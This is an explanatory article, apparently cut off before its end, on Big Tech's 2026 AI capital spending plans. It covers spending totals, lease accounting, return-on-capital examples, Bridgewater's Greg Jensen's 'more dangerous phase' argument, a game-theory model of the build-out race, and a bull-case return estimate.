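# Bubble or Generational Return: The Debate over Big Tech's 2026 AI Capital Spending

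## What did the companies plan to spend, and what is the dispute?

In the first weeks of 2026, four of the largest American technology companies told investors they planned to spend a combined total of about $650 billion that year on buildings, chips and power equipment. The four were Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram). With the software and cloud company Oracle, the total was roughly $710 billion. Most of this spending was for artificial intelligence (AI). The industry calls these five companies hyperscalers, a term for companies that run very large data centers and use the computing power themselves or rent it to others.

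Accountants call this kind of spending capital expenditure, or capex, because it buys long-lived assets rather than paying for wages or electricity. Some investors saw the plans as the worst misallocation of capital since the internet boom of 1999, while others saw the start of unusually high returns.

### The plans as the companies announced them

On January 28, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $115-135 billion for the year, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held on February 4, gave a range of $175-185 billion, about twice the company's 2025 spending of $91.4 billion. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, still expected to be short of computing capacity all year. The next day, Amazon (2026) announced the largest figure, about $200 billion, up from $131.8 billion of property and equipment purchases in 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy,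 anticipated "strong long-term return on invested capital", a term whose exact meaning matters to the whole dispute.

Microsoft gave no total for 2026 at that point. On its January call, Microsoft (2026) reported $37.5 billion of capex for October to December and said that capex would fall the following quarter. It had spent $34.9 billion from July to September, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company. Doubling the total for those two quarters gives about $145 billion. The widely used figure of "above $140 billion" for Microsoft is therefore an annualized rate of recent spending.

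In December 2025, Oracle raised its capital spending forecast for the fiscal year ending in May 2026 to about $50 billion, $15 billion more than it had forecast in September, Fortune (2025) reported. The forecast was unchanged in March, when Fortune (2026) compared it with the $21.2 billion Oracle spent in the previous fiscal year. Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, defended the increase by saying that the "vast majority" would go toward revenue-generating equipment for its data centers, CIO Dive reported.

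### Why the published totals run from $630 billion to $710 billion

The four companies' planned spending totals $650 billion (200 + 180 + 125 + 145) if we use the middle of each range and $145 billion for Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) gives the same total. Using the top of each range, $140 billion for Microsoft and an additional $50 billion for Oracle raises the total to $710 billion. These totals equal $1.78 billion and $1.95 billion a day, so the round figure of "$2 billion a day" fits the five-company total but overstates the four-company total by about 12%.

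The lower totals come mostly from a lower number for Microsoft. *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) uses the tops of the ranges for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which add up to $520 billion and leave about $110 billion for Microsoft. *Hyperscalers' $680 billion AI capital expenditure investment raises the stakes* (Wallace, 2026), whose total also includes Oracle, lists the same $110 billion for Microsoft. That figure is too low whether "this year" means the calendar year or Microsoft's fiscal year, which runs from July to June. Microsoft spent $72.4 billion in the first half of the fiscal year ending in June 2026 and another $41 billion in that year's last quarter.

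In a third February estimate, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put spending by all five companies at about $646 billion, according to Silicon Canals. That is less than Bloomberg's figure for four, so a headline total is of little use without a breakdown.

Leases make the figures even harder to compare. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of a building's life as a purchase on credit, called a finance lease. They treat a shorter lease as rent, called an operating lease. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capex in the quarter when the lease begins, which added $6.7 billion to its October-to-December figure. Meta counts only the principal it repays on finance leases, which was $2.5 billion in 2025. Amazon's $131.8 billion covers only purchases, not leases. None of the three counts operating leases, though Amazon took on $19.9 billion of assets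 through them in 2025.

Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery centers for its online shop, so GeekWire cautioned against comparing it directly with the others. Jassy said, however, that the money would go "predominantly" into AWS, Amazon's cloud business (PYMNTS, *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*). Some of the AWS spending also serves ordinary cloud customers. The credit research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would go to AI infrastructure, which would be a little under $490 billion of a $650 billion total. The share surely differs by company.

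Whatever the exact total, the planned spending was large relative to the size of the companies. In February estimates reported by Silicon Canals, CreditSights put 2026 capex at 54% of expected revenue for Meta, 47% for Microsoft, 46% for Alphabet and 25% for Amazon. The four companies spent about $410 billion in total in 2025, so spending $650 billion in 2026 would be an increase of nearly 60%.

### How the plans changed during the year

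Planned spending rose in the spring. On its April 29 call, Microsoft gave its first figure for calendar 2026, roughly $190 billion, and said that about $25 billion of this came from higher component prices. Chief financial officer Amy Hood had told analysts in January that more expensive memory chips would push up capital spending. By the middle of the year, Alphabet had raised its forecast to $195-205 billion and Meta to $125-145 billion, while Amazon's stayed at about $200 billion. Silicon Canals added up the midpoints and got $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025.

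The four companies' planned spending rose by $75 billion between February and the summer, with about $45 billion of the increase at Microsoft, $20 billion at Alphabet and $10 billion at Meta. Some of that increase reflects higher prices rather than more machines. Component inflation at Microsoft was $25 billion, which is more than half of the company's own increase and a third of the group's. The "more than half" figure is uncertain because Microsoft's February number was an extrapolation.

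The true share for the group may well be higher. Hood said in July that component prices were "impacting everybody equivalently". If higher prices took 13% of every company's budget, as they did at Microsoft ($25 billion of $190 billion), the cost across the four would be about $95 billion, more than the entire upward revision. This estimate is too crude to take literally, because the companies buy different mixes of equipment and may have allowed for some inflation in February. But the extra $75 billion cannot be read as $75 billion of extra computing capacity. Higher prices also hurt returns, because each server has to earn more to cover its cost.

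Microsoft's planned capex then fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion without any change in what the company meant to build. In July Microsoft (2026) lengthened the useful life it assumes for data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which are excluded from capex. Hood said expectations for the year were otherwise unchanged.

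Microsoft cut its annual spending forecast again in October, to about $170 billion, 陆涵之 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This time the company had spent less than it expected, $45.2 billion from July to September compared with a forecast of more than $50 billion. The shortfall was about the same size as the cut to the annual forecast. Microsoft again expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

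In its October 2026 coverage of investors' fears about the spending, Fortune reported that Amazon now planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The table compares the plans at each stage, in billions of dollars.

| | Spent in 2025 | February 2026 plan | Mid-2026 plan | Late October 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131.8 | about 200 | about 200 | about 220 |
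| Alphabet | 91.4 | 175-185 | 195-205 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | about 115* | about 145 (annualized) | about 190 | about 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115-135 | 125-145 | up to 145 |
| The four, midpoints | about 410 | 650 | 725 | |
| The four, tops of ranges | | 665 | 740 | 740 |

*What remains of the $410 billion after subtracting the other three.

The four companies' combined planned spending was $740 billion in both the summer and October. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion and Microsoft lowered its plan by $20 billion, but $15 billion of Microsoft's reduction came from the change in lease accounting. Under the old accounting, the October total would be about $755 billion. The $740 billion total works out to $2.03 billion a day, so the figure of $2 billion a day, which was slightly too high in February, is now accurate without counting Oracle.

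The make-up of the spending changed too, at least at Microsoft. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, puts the share of short-lived assets, mainly processors, at about 75% in the latest quarter, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier and two-thirds in the three quarters between. Hood had told analysts in July that this makes the company safer because processors arrive soon after they are ordered, so if demand weakens "you just slow down". That is true of processors Microsoft has yet to order, but the ones already installed add risk because they have far fewer years than a building to earn back their price.

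### A worked example: when does an investment earn its cost?

Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers. This is capital expenditure, or capex, and the company pays all of it in the first year. But if it expects the servers to last five years, it subtracts $20 million from its reported profit in each of those years. This annual charge is called depreciation, and the five years are the servers' useful life.

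Customers pay $40 million a year for the computing power. Electricity, staff and repairs cost $10 million, and the depreciation is $20 million, which leaves a yearly operating profit of $10 million. Tax at 20% takes $2 million, leaving $8 million after tax.

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. In the first year, operations bring in 40 − 10 − 2 = $28 million and the servers cost $100 million, so free cash flow is minus $72 million. In each of the next four years, it is plus $28 million. The first-year profit is still $8 million, and both figures are correct. Over the five years, profit and free cash flow each total $40 million.

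The companies' accounts show the same gap. Amazon's net income rose from $59.2 billion in 2024 to $77.7 billion in 2025, while its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion, mainly because it bought more equipment. Alphabet's capital spending was $91.4 billion in 2025, but it charged $21.1 billion of depreciation that year. The rest of that spending will reduce profits in later years, and Alphabet has told investors to expect depreciation to grow faster in 2026. Definitions of free cash flow vary slightly between companies. Meta subtracts principal repayments on finance leases as well as capital spending, which left it with $43.6 billion of free cash flow from $115.8 billion of operating cash in 2025.

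Return on invested capital (ROIC), the measure that Jassy invoked, is a company's yearly operating profit after tax divided by the capital tied up in the business. In the example, the yearly profit is $8 million. The capital starts at $100 million and falls by $20 million a year as the servers wear out, so the start-of-year amount averages $60 million over the five years. The return is therefore 8 ÷ 60, or 13.3%, on average capital, but 8 ÷ 100, or 8%, in the first year. A company whose equipment is nearly all new will look less profitable on this measure than it will later, if customers keep paying the same price for aging machines.

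Whether a 13.3% return is good depends on the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for the risk they take. If the cost of capital is 10%, the servers earn 3.3 percentage points more than required.

If customers pay $35 million a year instead of $40 million, a drop of one-eighth, operating profit falls to $5 million, or $4 million after tax, and ROIC falls to 6.7%. The company still reports a profit every year, and over five years it still collects $120 million on an outlay of $100 million. But its investors could have earned 10% elsewhere at the same risk. This is misallocation, meaning investment that earns less than its cost of capital.

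### Two questions inside the word "bubble"

People who call the boom a bubble may mean that the data centers will never earn back their cost, or that technology shares are too expensive. Only the second claim describes a bubble in the strict sense, which is when asset prices exceed what plausible future cash flows can support.

At a cost of capital of 10%, a dollar received in one year is worth about 91 cents today, and a dollar received in two years is worth about 83 cents. In the example, five annual receipts of $28 million, each at the end of its year, are therefore worth $106 million today. Five receipts of $24 million, the after-tax cash in the weaker case, are worth $91 million. These values can be compared with what investors might pay for a company that owns only these servers.

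| | Shares at a fair price | Shares overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| **Servers earn their cost** (ROIC 13.3%, worth $106 million) | The market values the company at $106 million. The investment was sound, and a buyer of the shares earns 10% a year. | The market values it at $150 million. The investment was just as sound, but a buyer of the shares loses money. |
| **Servers do not earn their cost** (ROIC 6.7%, worth $91 million) | The market values it at $91 million. The company has wasted $9 million, yet a buyer at this price earns 10% a year. | The market values it at $150 million. The company has wasted money, and the buyer of the shares loses far more. |

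The top right-hand box is a bubble without misallocation, and the bottom left-hand box is misallocation without a bubble. So neither a rise nor a fall in share prices proves whether the data centers were a good idea. Someone deciding whether to buy Microsoft shares needs to judge their price, while someone asking whether $650 billion would have done more good elsewhere needs to judge the returns on the spending. The returns take longer to judge because they depend on what customers pay over the whole life of the equipment.

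### Where the two sides stood in February

The pessimists were mainly concerned about returns and funding. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater argued that the boom had entered a more dangerous phase, in which spending grew exponentially and relied on outside funds. Wallace, a financial journalist, pointed to about $1.5 trillion of contracts that the hyperscalers and AI developers had signed but not yet turned into revenue, and thought markets had left almost no margin for error in delivering them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson who thought the build-out was justified, described the shareholders' view to Angelo: "you're taking all your cash and all your cash flow and investing it."

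The optimists pointed first to a shortage of computing power. Microsoft and Alphabet both said in their winter calls that customers wanted more than the companies could supply, and Luria argued that the build-out was growing with demand, not ahead of it. Hood added that much of what Microsoft was buying, including many of the AI processors, was already under contract to customers for most of its useful life. One estimate among investors put the return on the spending at 28%. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Angelo that there would be buyers even for surplus capacity, including state and federal governments.

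Thill's point is weaker than it sounds, because surplus capacity can find buyers and still lose money if the price is too low, as in the example above, where customers pay $35 million instead of $40 million. The shortage is better evidence, but it shows demand only from today's customers at today's prices, and the companies need revenue from the servers for years.

Pichai has argued that for Alphabet the risk of investing too little is much greater than the risk of investing too much. This may well be true, because a company that runs short of computing power could lose its place to a rival, while some idle servers would cost it relatively little. But the argument gives each company a reason to match the others' spending. As Silicon Canals observed, when every competitor reasons this way, their combined spending grows before anyone has shown that demand will cover it. Each of the four companies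 could be acting sensibly for its own shareholders while together they build more than customers will pay for.

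## Why did Greg Jensen call this a more dangerous phase?

Greg Jensen called this a "more dangerous phase" because he thought the AI build-out had begun to need more money than the technology companies earn, so people outside the industry could halt it by declining to fund it. He was nonetheless optimistic about AI and thought the companies were right to spend. Jensen joined Bridgewater, which manages money for large institutions, in 1996, and was one of its three co-chief investment officers when he developed the argument in texts published in December 2025, January 2026 and February 2026.

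### The argument from December to February

Jensen had already argued in a September 2024 essay that the AI bubble was still to come (Bridgewater, 2024). He also dismissed the worry that a few firms were doing all the spending and largely buying from one another. He thought it was a good sign that "the people who know the most are spending a lot".

By December 2025 he was more worried. OpenAI, the AI lab that makes ChatGPT, had announced a series of enormous investment deals that autumn, and its rivals had raised their own spending plans in response. Jensen, in *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*, gave four reasons why this "resource grab" was riskier than what came before:

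- Growth in computing now required a physical build-out that was itself growing exponentially and running into new constraints.
- The big technology companies had mostly paid for the early phase from their own free cash flow, and the next phase would need huge sums from elsewhere.
- AI shares, which he had thought cheap a year earlier, now had a good deal of future growth built into their prices.
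- AI accounted for roughly a third of US economic growth in 2025, by his estimate, which made it a "single point of failure".

In Bridgewater's January letter, *How We’re Processing the New Investment Regime*, Jensen and his fellow investment chiefs Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour argued that no company would slow down, because the largest could not accept falling even a few months behind a rival. In their view, any company that raised its AI spending forced the rest to do the same. They expected shortages of chips, electricity and scientists to limit the spending before any lack of demand did. They also assumed that some of the investment would prove uneconomic, and asked how much of it the eventual winners could absorb.

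The companies then announced their spending plans for 2026. In *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, Jensen used the same $650 billion total for the four companies and treated the weeks around the announcements as evidence that what he had described in December was happening.

### How the boom comes to depend on outsiders

The chain of events starts with a shortage of computing power. AI labs keep releasing better models, more people use them, and demand grows faster than anyone can build data centers. In February Jensen pointed to the rapid growth of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two Anthropic products that carry out programming and office tasks. The hyperscalers respond by investing more, hoping to "someday get ahead of the demand", as he put it.

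Their spending therefore grows by a large percentage each year instead of by a fixed amount. The planned increase for 2026 was 59%. Two more years at that rate would bring the four companies' spending to about $1.0 trillion in 2027 and $1.6 trillion in 2028, though Jensen did not predict that the rate would continue.

Very few businesses can increase their cash flow that fast. Amazon had $11.2 billion of free cash flow in 2025 and planned to spend about $68 billion more in 2026, so its operations had to bring in an extra $57 billion to avoid a deficit. The midpoint of Meta's February spending range, $125 billion, was more than the $115.8 billion of cash its operations produced in 2025.

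A company in this position can cut what it pays to shareholders or raise new money. It cuts payouts first because that is easier. Many large technology companies regularly buy back their own shares, which gives investors cash to invest elsewhere. If a company cancels a $20 billion buyback to build data centers, its shareholders have paid for the construction, since they have $20 billion less cash and a larger stake in data centers. When cutting buybacks no longer frees enough cash, the company sells bonds or new shares. Jensen counted both the cuts and the fundraising as demands on investors, who were "being asked to write huge checks" whether they provided new money or stopped receiving cash from buybacks.

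Expectations are also high, which makes share prices fragile. In early 2026 Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD each reported small disappointments in the businesses most exposed to AI, and each fell more than 10%. A small cut in expected growth can cause a drop this large. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, the payment will grow at a steady rate forever, and investors require a 10% annual return. A fair price is then $1 divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. With 7% growth, the share is worth 1 ÷ 0.03, or about $33. If investors lower their growth estimate to 6.5%, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.035, or about $29, which is 14% less. For a slower-growing company, the same half-point cut, from 3% to 2.5%, lowers the price by only 7%.

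Stocks can also fall because AI succeeds. OpenAI and Anthropic were raising money before going public, and Jensen argued that they had to show investors a path to enormous profits. Some of those profits, perhaps most, would come at the expense of other companies. When Anthropic and Google released new products that winter, shares in software companies, game developers and data providers dropped sharply. A pension fund that owns the whole market may therefore be financing an AI lab while losing money on the businesses the lab undercuts.

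The phase is dangerous because the companies' spending now depends partly on their share prices. In December Jensen wrote that a fall in share prices would not stop the spending, because the people in charge believed that with enough investment they could "control the universe". In February he warned that a big enough fall could reduce growth, partly because it would limit the companies' ability to raise capital, "as happened in 2000". Both can be true, because the December claim is about whether the companies want to spend and the February warning is about whether they can. A company that has to sell bonds or shares every few months can't ignore its share price the way a company that pays for its data centers out of its own profits can.

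### The boost to economic growth

In February Jensen estimated that technology investment had added 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025 and was on course to add 1 point in 2026. These estimates matter to his argument because the wider economy would lose that growth if the funding ran out.

Bridgewater's estimates of the boost to growth are less solid than they look. On January 7, according to the investment site Buyside Digest, the firm had estimated 1.4 points in 2026 and 1.5 in 2027. Its February figure for 2026 was lower, even though the companies had just announced more spending, so the two estimates may not have measured the same thing. The 0.5-point figure also doesn't fit easily with the December claim of a third of US growth, because the economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025 and 0.5 points is about a quarter of that.

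A rough check suggests that 1 point is somewhat high for the four companies alone. Their planned increase of $240 billion is about 0.8% of a $31 trillion economy, and some of that money goes to data centers abroad or to imported chips, neither of which adds to US output. Other companies' AI spending and new power plants would have to make up the difference. Prajakta Bhide, a strategist at the research firm MRB Partners, found in a January report quoted by Market Realist that AI spending had not been the largest driver of US growth in 2025. She also rejected the idea that the economy would have slumped without it.

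Even the growth that occurs may not benefit many people. *Beyond the hype cycle*, a conference summary on Top1000funds, notes that a significant part of Bridgewater's estimate comes from a few companies whose profits are unlikely to flow back into the economy, and that the boom does little for employment.

Still, one part of Jensen's worry holds under any reasonable estimate. Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. If the four companies spent $650 billion in 2026 and $650 billion again in 2027, their direct contribution to growth in 2027 would be zero. So the boost can disappear without a crash if investors decline to finance a further increase for even one year.

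### Why it was not a bubble call

Jensen's December note warned of a possible bubble, then described how the boom could get bigger. Many readers took him to be announcing a bubble. Reuters' *AI boom entering "dangerous" phase as Big Tech taps external capital* opened with the danger and quoted a single sentence from the note: "there is a reasonable probability that we will soon find ourselves in a bubble". In the sentences that followed, Jensen said he expected the science to keep improving. He thought a "Barnes and Noble moment" might come, in which companies everywhere realized that AI threatened them as Amazon had once threatened the bookseller, and began to invest out of fear. He also thought share prices could become "a lot more stretched" and central banks might make borrowing cheaper.

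Jensen was describing a bubble that had not yet inflated, which would have been a reason to own AI shares for a while. At the time, he still saw a favorable outlook for much of the industry.

The December note listed things that could go wrong. The companies might fail to raise the capital. A breakthrough in how computing power is supplied could make the new data centers obsolete. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could stop improving. Voters angry about power prices could push for much tougher regulation, perhaps by the 2028 election. Jensen expected none of these. He wrote that the companies would probably raise the capital, but that this "isn't yet a settled question".

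The February letter is even further from calling a bubble, and the part Bridgewater published doesn't use the word. Jensen reported that the companies saw investing as fast as they could as "an absolute strategic necessity", and added that Bridgewater agreed. He thought the recent swings in AI shares revealed little about the industry's long-term direction, since such swings are normal in a technology boom. The market had by then fallen about a tenth as much as it would need to fall to threaten growth.

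*Bridgewater Associates Issues, Structural warning. AI boom entering”dangerous phase*, an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, declared the "Self-Funding Era" of AI over. That went further than Jensen, who had written that the companies needed significant new capital on top of their own cash. He was warning about how the companies pay for the spending and how investors react to bad news. He did not claim that the data centers would earn less than their cost of capital, or that AI shares were already overpriced.

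### Why rivals keep spending when returns are uncertain

In their January letter, the three investment chiefs wrote that "straightforward game-theoretic calculations" rule out building more slowly, even if outside money is risky and the returns are unknown. They did not show the calculations, but a small example with invented numbers can illustrate them.

In a simple example, two companies, A and B, each have a business worth $100 billion. Each can spend $30 billion on an AI build-out or spend nothing. If only one builds, it takes $60 billion of business from the other. If both build, each spends the $30 billion and gains no business. The table shows what each company is worth afterwards, in billions of dollars.

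| Invented numbers | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 100, B 100 | A 40, B 130 |
| **A builds** | A 130, B 40 | A 70, B 70 |

If B holds back, A is worth $130 billion if it builds and $100 billion if it doesn't. If B builds, A is worth $70 billion if it builds and $40 billion if it doesn't. Building is better by $30 billion in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both build and are worth $70 billion each, although each would have been worth $100 billion if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't easily agree to hold back, because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

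Uncertainty does little to change the choice. Suppose A believes the probability that a lead in AI will matter is *p*. Building then brings A an average of $60 billion × *p* for a cost of $30 billion, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above one half. If a lead would take $90 billion of the rival's business, the threshold falls to one third. A board could therefore rationally approve a build-out that it thinks will probably prove unnecessary, much as people insure their houses.

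Jensen could call the spending both necessary and dangerous because building is the best choice for each company but leaves the group with less cash and more reliant on lenders.

### Are the payoffs really so lopsided?

The dilemma exists only if the business at stake is worth more than the build-out costs. Suppose a lone builder takes only $20 billion from its rival, because a latecomer can catch up cheaply. If B waits, A ends up with 90 by building and 100 by waiting. If B builds, A ends up with 70 by building and 80 by waiting. Each company then does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

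Bridgewater's own account of Google suggests that the January letter exaggerated the harm of being a few months behind. Jensen and Sekhon (2025), in *Google’s Gemini 3 Means AI’s “Resource Grab” Phase Is On*, judged that Google had taken the lead with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and that OpenAI lacked a leading model for the first time in three years. Google had therefore trailed for about three years and recovered. But it had kept investing throughout, and it had its own chips, its own data centers and a very profitable business to pay for them. Its recovery shows that a company can come back from having a weaker model, but not whether it could do so after it had stopped building.

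The table also leaves out any new business that AI might create. If building by both companies brought each of them $40 billion of new business, both would end up at 110, which is better than 100, and there would be no trap. Bridgewater thought something like this was possible because it expected AI to raise productivity across the economy. But in the January letter it also raised the possibility that "zealous competition" among technology companies might erode their profit margins and pass the gains on to customers. The build-out could then be good for the public but a poor investment for the people who paid for it.

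Competitive necessity explains why the spending continues, but it would do so equally well whether the returns turned out to be 28% or zero, so it isn't evidence that the spending will pay off.

### What would happen if lenders refused?

In the example, suppose both companies need to borrow the $30 billion and lenders turn them both away. Each company is then worth 100. The lenders have imposed the restraint that the companies could not agree on themselves. But the wider economy would lose the boost to growth, and builders would leave some projects half finished.

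If lenders instead refuse only B, A still builds, spends just as much, and is worth 130, while B is left with 40. This is closer to the real situation, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large cash flows and the AI labs do not. But the four companies would also be hurt, because the labs are among their largest customers, and a lab that cannot raise money cannot pay for the computing power they have built for it.

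Higher borrowing costs would do less to slow building than lenders refusing to lend. In the table, the cost of building has to double from $30 billion to $60 billion before holding back becomes as good a choice as building. Jensen and Sekhon likewise wrote that a modest rise in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, would not change the companies' behavior.

Lenders were still financing AI projects when Jensen gave his first warning. The bank UBS counted $125 billion of financing deals for AI data centers and related projects in 2025 up to November, compared with $15 billion in the same period of 2024, Reuters reported. Jensen and Sekhon expected OpenAI to keep raising money in the near future because it had the "implicit backing" of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which needed its customers to keep buying. By October 2026, *AI's future runs through credit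 desks* (Gul, 2026) was discussing a $500 billion AI financing push by Nvidia.

Some signs of strain appeared in the summer. TheStreet Pro's *AI giants begin to appear defenseless* described markets "starting to choke" on new securities, citing SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX's shares rose after it raised $85 billion, then fell back to the offering price in little more than a month. This is weak evidence that investors were refusing to provide capital, since those who bought in the offering had lost nothing and SpaceX had the money it raised.

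A government could also impose the restraint. In September Jensen suggested to The Information, a technology news site, that regulators might limit how much computing power one company can own, according to 杨's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He also proposed supervising any company with more than about 5% of US or global computing power the way regulators supervise the most important banks. Jensen was worried about concentrated power, not shareholders' returns, but a cap on every company would also remove the fear that a rival will build without limit.

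### Apple stayed out

Apple stayed out of the race, which suggests that not every large technology company had to join. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it spent about $13 billion on property and equipment, a tenth of what Amazon spent in calendar 2025, and about $90 billion buying back its own shares. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models, including those behind its voice assistant Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini.

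Apple could do this because it had less to lose by holding back. It earns most of its money from phones, other devices and the services that run on them. Its customers want a good assistant on the phone and may not care who trained it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing power, so holding back means turning away paying customers, who can go to a competitor the same day. In the table's terms, a lone builder would take perhaps $20 billion of business from Apple and $60 billion from a cloud company.

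Meta is harder to fit into Jensen's argument. It had no cloud business when it announced its February plan, and it earns its money from advertising on its own apps. It could have rented a model as Apple did. Meta's executives may have had good reasons to expect a return from building instead, such as better ad targeting or less dependence on a rival, but those reasons don't show that Meta had no choice.

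Apple's approach also works only because others are building. If Google and everyone else had held back too, Apple would have had no Gemini to rent. If the builders build too much, the price of computing power will fall and Apple will benefit. Apple's longer-term risks are that Google, which also competes with it in phones, could raise its price or keep its best model for itself, and that a new AI device could replace the phone. As a test of the January letter, Apple shows that the pressure to build depends heavily on the kind of business a company runs.

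### What Jensen said later in the year

Several of the winter forecasts held up well. In February Jensen expected the companies to spend more than they had announced, and by the summer the four had raised their plans by $75 billion. He also expected the boom to push up the price of technology equipment, and consistent with this, Microsoft reported higher component prices in April. Part of the extra spending only covered higher prices, so the two successes overlap.

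Bridgewater announced in the spring that the Barnes and Noble moment had arrived. In *The Accelerating Resource Grabs in AI and Modern Mercantilism*, its three investment chiefs wrote that "AI's bet on science has paid off", that tools such as Claude Code were earning significant profits, and that companies would have to ration computing power. The evidence for a general panic among businesses was weaker. By June, fewer than 20% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, a figure Jensen cited in *Assessing AI’s Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*. He expected the shortage of computing power to last "well into next year and beyond". He saw that it gave the hyperscalers a reason to build, but also made AI expensive and unreliable enough to put some companies off using it.

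By July the investment case had changed. Bridgewater's *From Our CIOs* (2026) estimated that AI capital spending made up roughly a quarter of global growth, and judged that markets had caught up with it, leaving shareholders less to gain. Bridgewater again thought that higher interest rates or a moderate fall in share prices would be unlikely to stop the spending. It also said that the whole expansion relied on investors' willingness to finance it.

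Jensen had left the funding problem open in December. On July 28, in *A Critical Time for AI*, he warned clients that AI labs faced a "looming crunch for capital" (Jensen, 2026). He saw risks to their revenue from regulation, from customers' difficulties in adopting AI and from cheaper competing models. An undated Chinese summary of his views, 华尔街见闻's *桥水：AI明年需要1万亿美元，OpenAI现金年初耗尽*, reports that the AI industry needed about $643 billion of capital in 2026 and might need $1 trillion in 2027, and that OpenAI might need new funding early in 2027.

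In the winter, Jensen worried that demand was so strong that the companies would spend more cash than they had. In July his emphasis shifted, and he also worried that the labs' revenue might grow too slowly for anyone to fund them. That is closer to what the pessimists had been arguing. If the labs are the weak point, large cash flows at Microsoft or Amazon offer less protection than they seem to, because part of that cash is supposed to come from the labs.

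Jensen had money at stake, but it is hard to tell which way this would bias him. Bridgewater's letters carry a notice that the firm may have a significant financial interest in the securities it discusses, and that its positions "may, and often will, vary" from its published conclusions. According to 东方财富网's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026), Jensen was also an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic. If he still held those stakes in July, his public warning that the labs would struggle to raise money went against his own interest, which is some reason to take it seriously. The February letter is harder to judge because Bridgewater did not disclose its holdings there.

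Jensen was more open about Bridgewater's investments in September, when he told The Information that the firm held only a very small position in AI infrastructure, according to 董, in *桥水基金：AI基建交易大多已被定价，仅持有“很小仓位”*. He said it had been a great trade two years earlier, but share prices now reflected most of the expected growth, and he was more interested in companies that AI would disrupt or improve. Bridgewater had modeled data center construction up to 2028, and Jensen thought investors were still slightly underestimating how much the industry would build by then, provided that financing trouble or construction delays didn't seriously interrupt it.

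## How does the case for a generational return work?

Competitive pressure would keep the companies spending even if the data centers never earned back their cost, so the case for high returns needs a separate argument. InvestorPlace's *The AI Capex Debate*, published in February 2026, offers one. It considers whether the spending is "misallocation or generational ROIC" (return on invested capital) and estimates that this return will eventually reach about 28%.

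InvestorPlace sells stock recommendations, so it gains when readers feel optimistic about AI shares. The article ends by advertising a way to buy into an AI company for less than $10 before it goes public. But the article shows most of its arithmetic, so readers can check it.

### The estimate, step by step

The estimate is for a year about two decades from now, when AI has matured and brings in money from three groups of customers:

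- **Consumers.** About 625 million subscribers pay an average of $16 a month, or $120 billion a year.
- **Employers of knowledge workers.** Some 560 million lawyers, analysts, engineers and similar workers earn about $32 trillion a year. AI automates 40% of their work, and the companies selling it charge 20% of the pay it replaces, which gives $2.56 trillion.
- **Employers of physical workers.** About 3 billion people in factories, farms, warehouses and similar places earn about $39 trillion a year. Companies lease out robots that do roughly 40% of the work machines can take over, for $4-5 trillion.

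InvestorPlace rounds the total revenue to $7 trillion, which leaves about $4.3 trillion for robots. At an operating margin of 32%, that total would produce $2.24 trillion of profit, or $1.77 trillion after a 21% tax. By InvestorPlace's count, the companies in the S&P 500 together currently earn about $1.5 trillion after tax.

On the capital side, the hyperscalers spend $700 billion a year for 20 years, or $14 trillion. Between 55% and 60% of this replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment. The remaining $5.9 trillion adds to the existing $0.5 trillion of infrastructure, for a total of $6.4 trillion in invested capital. Dividing $1.77 trillion by $6.4 trillion gives 27.7%.

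In InvestorPlace's bull case, revenue is $10 trillion, the margin is 40% and ROIC is about 49%. Capital stays at $6.4 trillion, so this case assumes the industry earns 43% more revenue from the same data centers.

The bear case assumes less than half the revenue, thinner margins and higher taxes, which gives an ROIC of 7.7%. InvestorPlace doesn't list the exact inputs, but revenue of $3.3 trillion, a 20% margin and a 25% tax rate would produce that figure. It describes 7.7% as "barely above cost of capital", yet elsewhere in the article it uses a 12% cost of capital, which would make the bear case plainly a misallocation.

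### Half of the profit comes from robots

The result depends much more on knowledge work than on consumer subscriptions. Without subscriptions, ROIC would fall by less than one percentage point. If sellers could charge only 10% of the knowledge workers' pay they replace, instead of 20%, ROIC would fall by about six points.

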